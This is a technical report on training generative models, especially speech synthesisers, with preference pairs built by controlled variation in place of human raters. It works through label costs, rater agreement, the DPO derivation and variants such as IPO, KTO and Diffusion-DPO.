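# Preference optimisation without raters: building preference pairs by controlled variation

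## Preference pairs and why raters are hard to find

Preference optimisation trains a generative model on comparisons between outputs. A generative model is a program that produces text, speech, sound, images or video from a prompt, such as a question, a script to read aloud or a description of a picture. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers adjust the model so that it favours the chosen output more strongly than before. The marks usually come from raters, people who read, watch or listen to both outputs and pick the better one.

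For example, a speech synthesiser, a model that reads text aloud, might produce two recordings of the sentence "The bass player arrived late." In the chosen recording, it pronounces "bass" like "base", which is right for the instrument. In the rejected one, it rhymes the word with "gas", which would be right for the fish. The voice, pace and sound quality are the same in both, so the model can learn only from the difference in how "bass" is pronounced.

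### Why comparisons come after examples

Language models usually go through two stages of training before they learn from comparisons, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* by Xiao, Wang and colleagues. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on good answers to sample requests, which teaches it to follow basic instructions. Preference training comes next, because the model still often misses what its users want. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the original task, since predicting the next word well is not the same as giving a helpful or honest answer.

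More examples would help only up to a point. They show the model what good output looks like, but they do little about the particular mistakes it makes. A synthesiser can train on thousands of hours of correct speech and still occasionally pronounce "bass" as the fish in a sentence about a band, because nothing in the recordings marks that pronunciation as an error. Zhou, Liu and Cao describe a related problem in *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*. When a model learns from examples, it predicts each next piece from a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Training on samples that the model itself generated and a person has judged narrows this gap between training and use.

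Comparisons also suit work that has no single right answer, such as a translation or a story, and they require less skill from the rater. Someone who cannot record a fluent sentence in mixed Chinese and English can still hear which of two synthetic versions is garbled.

Preference pairs can be used in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to the raters' choices, then trains the generator to score well on that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs, which is simpler and takes less compute. DPO doesn't reduce the number of pairs that people have to label.

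### What a human label costs

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 pairs of chatbot answers, collected for NVIDIA with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair, so the dataset contains at least 120,000 judgements. For each one, a rater read a conversation of about 2,600 characters on average and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, marked a preference on a six-step scale, and wrote a sentence or two to justify it. Raters could search the web but were not allowed to use language models.

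Estimates of the price per pair range from 10 cents to $1.55. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put it at $1.30 to $1.55 for English chat data. They divided a crowdwork bill of at least $60,000, reported in 2022, by the 39,000 to 45,000 items it had bought. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range, 10 to 70 cents, for a team of fewer than 20 trained raters who worked for roughly nine months. For *SpeechJudge* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hired 69 professional raters for two months to compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech recordings. They valued the work at about $70,000, which is about 70 cents a pair, or under 30 cents per judgement.

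A large laboratory can easily pay such sums, but a group with a small budget gains little from the few human labels it can buy. At $1.30 a pair, $1,000 pays for 769 pairs. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three mid-sized language models on human-labelled sets of that size or smaller, the models mostly stayed near their untrained level, and one got worse. A separate language model acting as judge preferred that model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. The model needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to its starting level. A group with a few hundred dollars may therefore be better off buying no human labels than buying a few hundred.

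Raters are expensive partly because comparisons take time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard question took raters 419 seconds, about seven minutes. Audio has the further problem that raters can't skim it. As Zhou and colleagues note, a rater has to play a clip to the end, and sometimes plays it several times to remember it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured the difference by giving people the same chatbot answers either as text or as synthetic speech, with no skipping on the first play. A comparison took 79 seconds in text and 136 in audio. In almost a quarter of the audio trials, the listener went back to the first clip after hearing the second. Video also plays at a fixed speed, and raters have to watch the picture as well.

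A single rater's verdict is also a weak label. Zhang and colleagues found that two randomly chosen raters agreed on which recording sounded more natural only 50.7% of the time when "tie" was an option, and 69.0% of the time with ties excluded. Banerjee and colleagues compared answers themselves in a small check of 50 comparisons per task. Their two raters agreed on 80% of the general chatbot comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

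The standard remedy is to ask more people. Broukhim and colleagues worked out how many are needed using the intraclass correlation, a statistic that approaches 1 when the raters' scores reliably separate better outputs from worse ones and 0 when they share no information. A single rater scored 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, which is poor by the usual conventions. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability, and about nine gave 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, roughly the border of "good". At 136 seconds per listener, one dependable label from nine listeners takes 20 minutes of paid listening and costs about $4 at the study's rate of $12 an hour. The listeners were American and heard synthetic readings of text that language models had written for the page, so the exact numbers may not apply to other material.

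HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with large disagreements counting more) of 0.89 among its raters. But Wang and colleagues calculated that figure after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes the finished dataset and is a poor guide to the agreement a new team should expect from its first raters.

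Raters also need to be qualified to judge the material. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for the science questions, experience of software work for the programming questions, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Medicine and law are expensive to rate because an answer about a drug dose needs a clinician to check it and a contract clause needs a lawyer, and both can earn more doing other work. Even ordinary listening can require an unusual combination of skills. To compare Japanese recordings against an English original, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, had to find native Japanese speakers who also understood English. They recruited 20 and obtained three judgements on each of about 600 comparisons. The SpeechJudge figures also reflect how well raters were matched to the material. Its raters, mostly native speakers of Mandarin, agreed on 74.4%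 of ordinary Chinese pairs and 61.7% of ordinary English ones, although better English synthesis may account for some of the gap by making the differences harder to hear. For many languages, there is hardly anyone to recruit.

Labels also become outdated. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and Wang and colleagues themselves criticise older datasets for relying on the output of weak models. Pairs that expose the mistakes of one generation of models may be of little use for training the next. The same problem affects speech data. *TTSDS2* (2025), a study of how to evaluate speech synthesisers, paid 200 listeners $10 each for about half an hour of rating, and reported that the public rating sets of comparable size all used speech from synthesisers that had not yet reached human quality.

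Preference labels collected in one medium are also unreliable in another. Broukhim and colleagues compared the winners that readers and listeners picked from the same 100 pairs of answers, and the two groups agreed on 53, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. If a developer converts a text dataset to speech and keeps the old labels, many of them may not match listeners' preferences.

### A judge, a metric, or a pair with a known answer

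Developers who cannot get enough raters have three substitutes, which differ in where the label comes from.

A judge is a model that compares or scores outputs in place of a rater. For the bass recordings, it would be a model that accepts audio, instructed to pick the clip in which the sentence is read correctly. Judges are very cheap. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents a pair, including the cost of generating the conversation and both answers. Their models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars spent on these pairs, but another judge did the final scoring, which may overstate the benefit of training on judge-labelled data.

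The weakness of using a model as the judge is that its mistakes become the labels. Wang and colleagues warn that a dataset can be no better than its judge, and that GPT-4, often the judge in earlier datasets, tends to prefer its own answers. Model judges make frequent errors on speech. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested several on 1,000 SpeechJudge pairs for which the raters' choice was unanimous, so human disagreement cannot explain the errors. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the raters' choice 69.1% of the time. Huo and colleagues tried the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on their Japanese comparisons and got 71.3%, while a typical listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. The human figure is somewhat generous, because each listener's own vote counted towards that majority.

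An automatic metric is a computed score for one quality of an output. The usual one for synthetic speech is word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program divides the number of words that differ from the script by the script's length. The recording with fewer errors becomes the chosen one. This costs almost nothing and gives repeatable results, but it detects only errors that change the transcript. It would probably fail on the bass recordings, because a recogniser will still write "bass" when the word is pronounced like the fish, so both clips would get a perfect score.

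A metric for one quality also works poorly for another. On the same SpeechJudge pairs, word error rate identified the more natural recording 57.9% of the time. This was a hard test, however, because Zhang and colleagues had already removed pairs with a large gap in word error rate so that garbled words would not obscure differences in naturalness.

The remaining substitute is to build the pair so that its maker knows beforehand which item is better. For example, someone gives the synthesiser the correct pronunciation of "bass" for one recording and a deliberately wrong one for the other, keeping the voice, script and settings the same. The resulting label is a constructed label. Changing one property while holding the rest as fixed as possible is called controlled variation, and the rest of this report is about it. This method doesn't need a listener or a judge to pick the better recording,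 but the maker must trust that the synthesiser really produced the error and that the wrong recording didn't turn out better in some other way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*, built rejected recordings in much this way. They gave synthesisers respelled scripts, turning "A panda eats shoots and leaves" into "A pan duh eights shots n leafs". This is a blunter change than the one in the bass pair because it damages several words at once. Respelling produced only some of their roughly 250,000 pairs. For other pairs, they generated several recordings of an unaltered script, used word error rate to pick the best and worst, and had listeners check a sample of these pairs.

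Such mixtures are common, and a small amount of human work often guides a large amount of automatic labelling. Huo and colleagues used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to find which acoustic metrics agreed with listeners, gave those metrics to a judge as hints, and had the judge label more than 10,000 further comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters chose between two answers and also marked the passages they disliked, and each marked passage yielded one extra synthetic pair. The marking added 36 seconds to a seven-minute task and raised the number of pairs per task from one to about ten.

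## How direct preference optimisation learns from a pair

DPO needs a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. It does not use the source of the label, so it works the same way on the two "bass" recordings, whose maker knew the answer beforehand, as on a pair that listeners compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and one of their experiments used no raters. To train a language model to write positive film reviews, they sampled pairs of continuations and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one.

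Their derivation starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback and removes its reward model with a few lines of algebra.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose that every output has a reward, a number for how well it answers its prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Raters reveal rewards only indirectly, through their choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the two by giving the probability that output $y_1$ wins a comparison with $y_2$:

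$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Only the difference between the rewards affects these probabilities, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves them unchanged.

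In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the chosen output (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). A good reward model gives the recorded choices a high probability. Developers therefore train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

### The best policy under a penalty

A generator that simply maximised this reward would probably drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. It might also settle on a single high-scoring answer and lose its variety. Developers guard against both by charging the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is usually a copy of the generator from just before preference training. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives to output $y$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid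 x)$ be the reference model's probability for the same output. Training then aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ is the average over outputs that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

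This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalising term $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that this policy is optimal. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to maximise into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The $Z$ term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum occurs when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

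A smaller $\beta$ makes the best policy favour the higher-reward output more strongly. For example, a synthesiser might have only two possible readings of "bass", each with a reference probability of 50%. If the correct reading's reward is higher by 1, the best policy chooses it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Removing the reward model

Nobody can use the solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possibilities. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead:

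$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\, \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

The first term depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is a probability of choice written purely in terms of the two models. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and trained it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

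$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\, \log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = g(y_w) - g(y_l), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs. The gain $g(y)$ is the log-probability of output $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin $m$ is the gain of the chosen output minus the gain of the rejected one, so it measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen output than the reference model does. The scaled margin is $\beta m$.

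The training data must list both recordings in a constructed pair under the original script, even if the rejected one came from a respelled script. With different prompts, the two recordings would have different $Z$ terms, which would not cancel, and the loss would no longer follow from the derivation.

For a language model, or a speech model that produces audio tokens one after another, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the sum of each token's log-probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. If two outputs start the same way, the tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both halves of the margin and cancel. After the first difference, even identical tokens can contribute different amounts, because the tokens before them differ.

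### A worked pair

Suppose the reference model gives the correct "bass" recording a log-probability of −40 nats and the wrong one −38 nats. Each additional nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72, so the wrong recording is about seven times as likely as the correct one. The policy starts training identical to the reference model, so the margin is initially 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$.

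After some updates, the policy assigns log-probabilities of −38 to the correct recording and −41 to the wrong one, so the correct recording is now about 20 times as likely. It has gained 2 nats and the wrong one has lost 3, which makes a margin of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting used for DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the scaled margin is 0.5. The probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice has risen from 50% to 62%, and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

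The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen output had fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected output by 6. The probability of the chosen output sometimes falls during DPO, an effect called likelihood displacement.

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, is for a single pair

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \Big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big)$$

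Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen output's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight. It shrinks as the margin grows, as these values for $\beta = 0.1$ show:

| Margin (nats) | Scaled margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
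| 20 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. As training goes on, pairs with large margins count for less, and the updates come mostly from pairs that the policy still ranks poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left the weight out.

The same weighting makes DPO sensitive to wrong labels. If someone swaps the two "bass" recordings by mistake, the correctly labelled pairs push the policy in the opposite direction to the swapped pair. The swapped pair's margin becomes negative, so its weight rises towards 1 and it ends up influencing the policy more than a correct pair does.

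Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the film review experiment, at every distance from the reference model, DPO reached a higher reward than the other methods, including a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that had access to the classifier's scores during training. Because the same classifier labelled the pairs and scored the results, the experiment shows that DPO optimises a given preference efficiently, but not whether readers would have liked the reviews. On summaries of Reddit posts, where people had labelled the pairs, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

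### Generators without a computable probability

The margin requires the probability of a complete output, and many generators of images, video and sound have no practical way to compute it. Diffusion models are the main example. To train one, developers mix a real recording or picture $y$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisier version $y_t$, where $t$ is the noise level. The network estimates the noise in $y_t$, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many sequences of intermediate versions can lead to the same output, so computing its probability means adding up the contributions of all of them.

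Wallace and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO, which Majumder, Hung and colleagues later used to train a sound generator in *Tango 2* (2024). The method replaces log-probabilities with denoising errors, since a model that can accurately remove the noise from a recording generally also gives that recording a high probability. For an output $y$, define

$$\Delta(y) = \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x) \big\|^2 - \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t, t, x) \big\|^2$$

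where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the noise estimates of the policy and the reference model. If $\Delta(y)$ is negative, the policy has become better than the reference model at denoising $y$, which corresponds to a gain in log-probability. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big( -\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \big( \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) \big) \Big)$$

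Here $T$ is the number of noise levels, $\omega_t$ is a weight for level $t$, and the average runs over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise. Suppose both models start with an error of 1.00 on each recording, and training lowers the policy's error on the chosen recording to 0.90 and raises it on the rejected one to 1.15. The difference $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ is then −0.25. If $\beta T \omega_t$ equals 2, the scaled margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, as in the worked pair.

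The loss is approximate because each update uses one randomly drawn noise level instead of the whole path from noise to recording. If the two recordings also receive separate draws of noise, part of the measured difference between them comes from the noise. That part averages out over many updates, but if the recordings differ in a single vowel, it may be large compared with the difference due to the vowel.

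Flow-matching models, which include many recent speech synthesisers, follow a straight line from noise to output. At time $t$ between 0 and 1, the point on the line is $y_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,y$, and the direction of travel is always $y - \epsilon$. The network predicts this direction, or velocity. Zhang and colleagues derived a DPO loss for such models when they built their dataset of respelled scripts. They treated the squared error of the predicted velocity as the exponent of a Gaussian distribution, so that a smaller error means a higher probability:

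$$\Delta_v(y) = \big\| v_\theta(y_t, t, x) - (y - \epsilon) \big\|^2 - \big\| v_{\text{ref}}(y_t, t, x) - (y - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-FM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big( -\beta\, \big( \Delta_v(y_w) - \Delta_v(y_l) \big) \Big)$$

Here $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict. The derivation absorbs $\beta$ into the width of the Gaussian, but the final loss still contains it, so $\beta$ is best read here as a free scale that developers have to tune. A value of 0.1 has no special meaning outside language models, because a squared error grows with the number of values in the recording.

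Masked generators represent an output as a sequence of tokens, hide some of them and predict the hidden ones from the rest. Zhang and colleagues gave these models a loss close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-MGM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid y_{w,t},\, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid y_{w,t},\, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid y_{l,t},\, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid y_{l,t},\, x)} \right)$$

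In this loss, $y_{w,t}$ and $y_{l,t}$ are the partly hidden outputs. The term $\log p_\theta(y_w \mid y_{w,t}, x)$ is the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the hidden tokens of the chosen output, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's equivalent. These are true log-probabilities, but they cover only the hidden tokens, so if the mask leaves the word "bass" visible in both recordings, that update does little to teach the model how to pronounce it.

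### Labels that are always certain

Disagreement among raters limits how far DPO pushes a pair apart. Suppose 80 of 100 raters pick the correct reading of "bass" and 20 pick the other. The 80 labels push the margin $m$ up, the 20 push it down, and the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a margin of about 14 nats.

No raters disagree about a constructed label, so the loss on the pair is always $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. This loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows and has no minimum, so there is no margin at which it treats the pair as learned. At a margin of 50 nats, the update has a tiny weight but still pushes the two outputs further apart.

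Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If one output wins every time, the model can match that only with an infinite difference in reward. That difference outweighs any finite penalty, so the best policy gives the losing output a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three possible outputs, where DPO learned to always produce the one that beat both others, at every penalty strength they tried. They also found that DPO pushed an output that never won towards zero probability, and the rejected outputs in a constructed dataset never win.

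Data from raters can have the same problem. If only one or two people compare each pair, a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100%. But raters also contradict each other on similar pairs, and because the policy generalises across pairs, those contradictions probably restrain it somewhat. Constructed labels are consistent by design, so they don't provide this restraint. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

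In practice, developers stop training long before any margin becomes infinite, so the damage depends on how long the run lasts. Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with DPO on a fixed set of human-labelled summaries. Its win rate against the starting model rose at first, then dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. The run shows that a real language model can overfit a fixed set of pairs fairly early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labels being certain, because the summaries also came from a different model.

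### A finite target, and other changes to the method

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning. On that scale, going from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% counts almost six times as much as going from 50% to 60%, and certainty is infinitely far away. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair is

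$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big( m - \frac{1}{2\tau} \Big)^2$$

where $m$ is the same margin as before and $\tau$, like $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The target comes from entering each pair twice. In the order chosen-rejected, the margin should be $1/\tau$. In the reverse order it should be 0, and the best compromise lies halfway between. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats, which is exactly the margin in the worked pair. IPO would stop there, and if the margin went on to 7 it would pull it back.

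The penalty now works even when the label is certain. With two outputs that start at 50% each, IPO's best policy picks the winner 51% of the time at $\tau = 10$, 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$. DPO's best policy picks it 100% of the time at all three values of $\tau$.

A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO moves each pair by the same amount, wherever the reference model started. If the reference model favours the wrong pronunciation by 8 nats and the target is 5, a policy with a perfect IPO loss will still favour it by 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that IPO limits the change in the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, but both probabilities can still move far from where they started. *How Sampling Shapes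 LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's best policy as an explicit function of how the compared outputs were sampled, which suggests that anyone who designs the rejected outputs also influences the final policy.

The original evidence for IPO comes from simulations with three or four possible outputs, and its advantage is less clear for language models. Guo and colleagues had people score summaries from 1 to 5 and reported an average of 3.46 for DPO and 2.93 for IPO, with both methods trained on the same fixed data. The scores come from separate comparisons, and the IPO run used a target of only half a nat, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap. For constructed pairs, IPO is a reasonable choice when margins grow excessively, provided the developer checks the target against the reference model's initial preferences.

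Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed in *KTO* (2024), learns from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. It compares each output's gain in log-probability with a reference point shared by the whole batch, and outputs with extreme gains or losses have almost no influence. Mislabelled outputs may therefore do less harm than under DPO, although KTO can also neglect examples that are correct but difficult. When Ethayarajh and colleagues switched from DPO to KTO on one set of chatbot data, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 40.0% to 53.5%, and it still reached 50.0% when they kept only one output from each pair. The drawback for controlled variation is that KTO never compares the two "bass" recordings directly, so their shared voice and pace cancel only on average across the dataset, and only if both recordings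 stay in it.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but draws new pairs from the current policy throughout training and uses a judge to label them. This addresses a weakness of fixed datasets, whose pairs look less and less like the policy's outputs as the policy changes. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same drift in diffusion models. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, human raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and ordinary DPO's 8% of the time, with the rest tied. The online model was also trained on labels from a much larger model, while ordinary DPO used older human labels, so fresh pairs may not account for the whole difference. Someone who builds pairs by controlled variation can get part of the benefit without a judge by periodically rebuilding them with the updated generator.

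## Why change only one attribute

The two "bass" recordings differ only in how the synthesiser pronounces one word. If they also differed in pace, the label could not show whether pronunciation or pace made the chosen recording better.

### How shared attributes cancel

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, such as accuracy, length and politeness:

$$r(x,y) = b(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, a_k(x,y)$$

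Here $a_k(x,y)$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in output $y$, $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that attribute, and $b(x)$ is a part that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \Delta a_k, \qquad \Delta a_k = a_k(x,y_w) - a_k(x,y_l)$$

The prompt term cancels, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO. Any attribute equal in both outputs also cancels, because its $\Delta a_k$ is zero. If only the target attribute differs, one term of the sum remains, and the label gives information about that attribute alone.

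For example, suppose that a chatbot's chosen answer is 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit longer than the rejected one. If 88% of raters choose it, the reward difference is 2, so the weights on accuracy and length must add up to 2. Many combinations of weights do, and the table gives the reward difference that three of them predict for this pair of answers and for two other pairs.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Accurate and long against inaccurate and short | Accurate and short against inaccurate and long | Accurate against inaccurate, equal length |
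|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| (0, 2) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | +1 |

All three weightings explain the original label equally well, but they predict very different preferences between an accurate short answer and an inaccurate long one. A pair of answers of equal length isolates the weight on accuracy. If 88% of raters again choose the accurate answer, that weight is 2, and the original pair then implies that length has a weight of 0. A constructed label shows that accuracy has a positive weight, which rules out (0, 2), but it can't show how large the weight is because the label is always certain.

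The same algebra applies to DPO. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) works it out for a log-linear policy, one whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of attributes minus a normalising term. If $\theta_k$ is the policy's weight on attribute $k$, the margin is

$$m = \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_{\text{ref},k})\, \Delta a_k$$

Each update changes $\theta_k$ in proportion to $\Delta a_k$. On the pair that differs by 1 in both accuracy and length, DPO therefore raises both weights equally (the (1, 1) row of the table), and the policy becomes both more accurate and more long-winded. If the chosen answer were longer by 3 units instead of 1, the length weight would rise three times as much as the accuracy weight.

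### When attributes rise and fall together

Good qualities often occur together in real answers, which makes them hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, hid both scores from the reward model, and varied the correlation between them in the training pairs.

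When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the reward model picked the better answer in 69.3% of new pairs from the same distribution. At a correlation of 0.9 it did so in 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown a problem. But on pairs where the two qualities favoured different answers, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. These pairs were harder even for the model trained without correlation, so the correlation itself lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63. More data would eventually separate the two qualities, since they are not perfectly correlated, but a developer with few pairs cannot rely on that.

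Measuring the confound does not always help. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on content, and gives the reward model the exact length of each answer but a noisy measure of its content. The model puts some weight on length, because length carries information about content that the noisy measure misses. A generator could then raise its score by adding words. Pairs of equal length prevent this, however poor the measure of content, because they give the model no length difference to use.

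### What a one-attribute pair leaves undecided

When the two answers in a pair are equally long, $\Delta a_k$ for length is zero, so every weight on length fits the label equally well. In the log-linear case, DPO leaves that weight at its value in the reference model. If the reference model pads its answers, training on equal-length pairs about accuracy will produce a more accurate model that still pads. To stop the padding, a developer also needs pairs in which the chosen answer is more concise.

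Attributes can also interact. Suppose the reward contains an extra term, −0.5 × accuracy × length, because readers are less likely to notice a correct fact in a long answer. If accuracy has a weight of 2 in its own term, each unit of accuracy adds 1.5 to the reward in answers of length 1 and nothing in answers of length 4. Length doesn't cancel from the extra term even when both answers in a pair are equally long, so the pair measures the value of accuracy only at that length.

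Prompts can interact with attributes too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should be more concise than a story. Pairs built only from summaries could teach a model to write stories that are too short. The remedy is to vary the prompts, lengths and voices between pairs while keeping them equal within each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly define the effect of an attribute as the chance that an output with the attribute beats an otherwise equal output without it, averaged over the values the other attributes can take.

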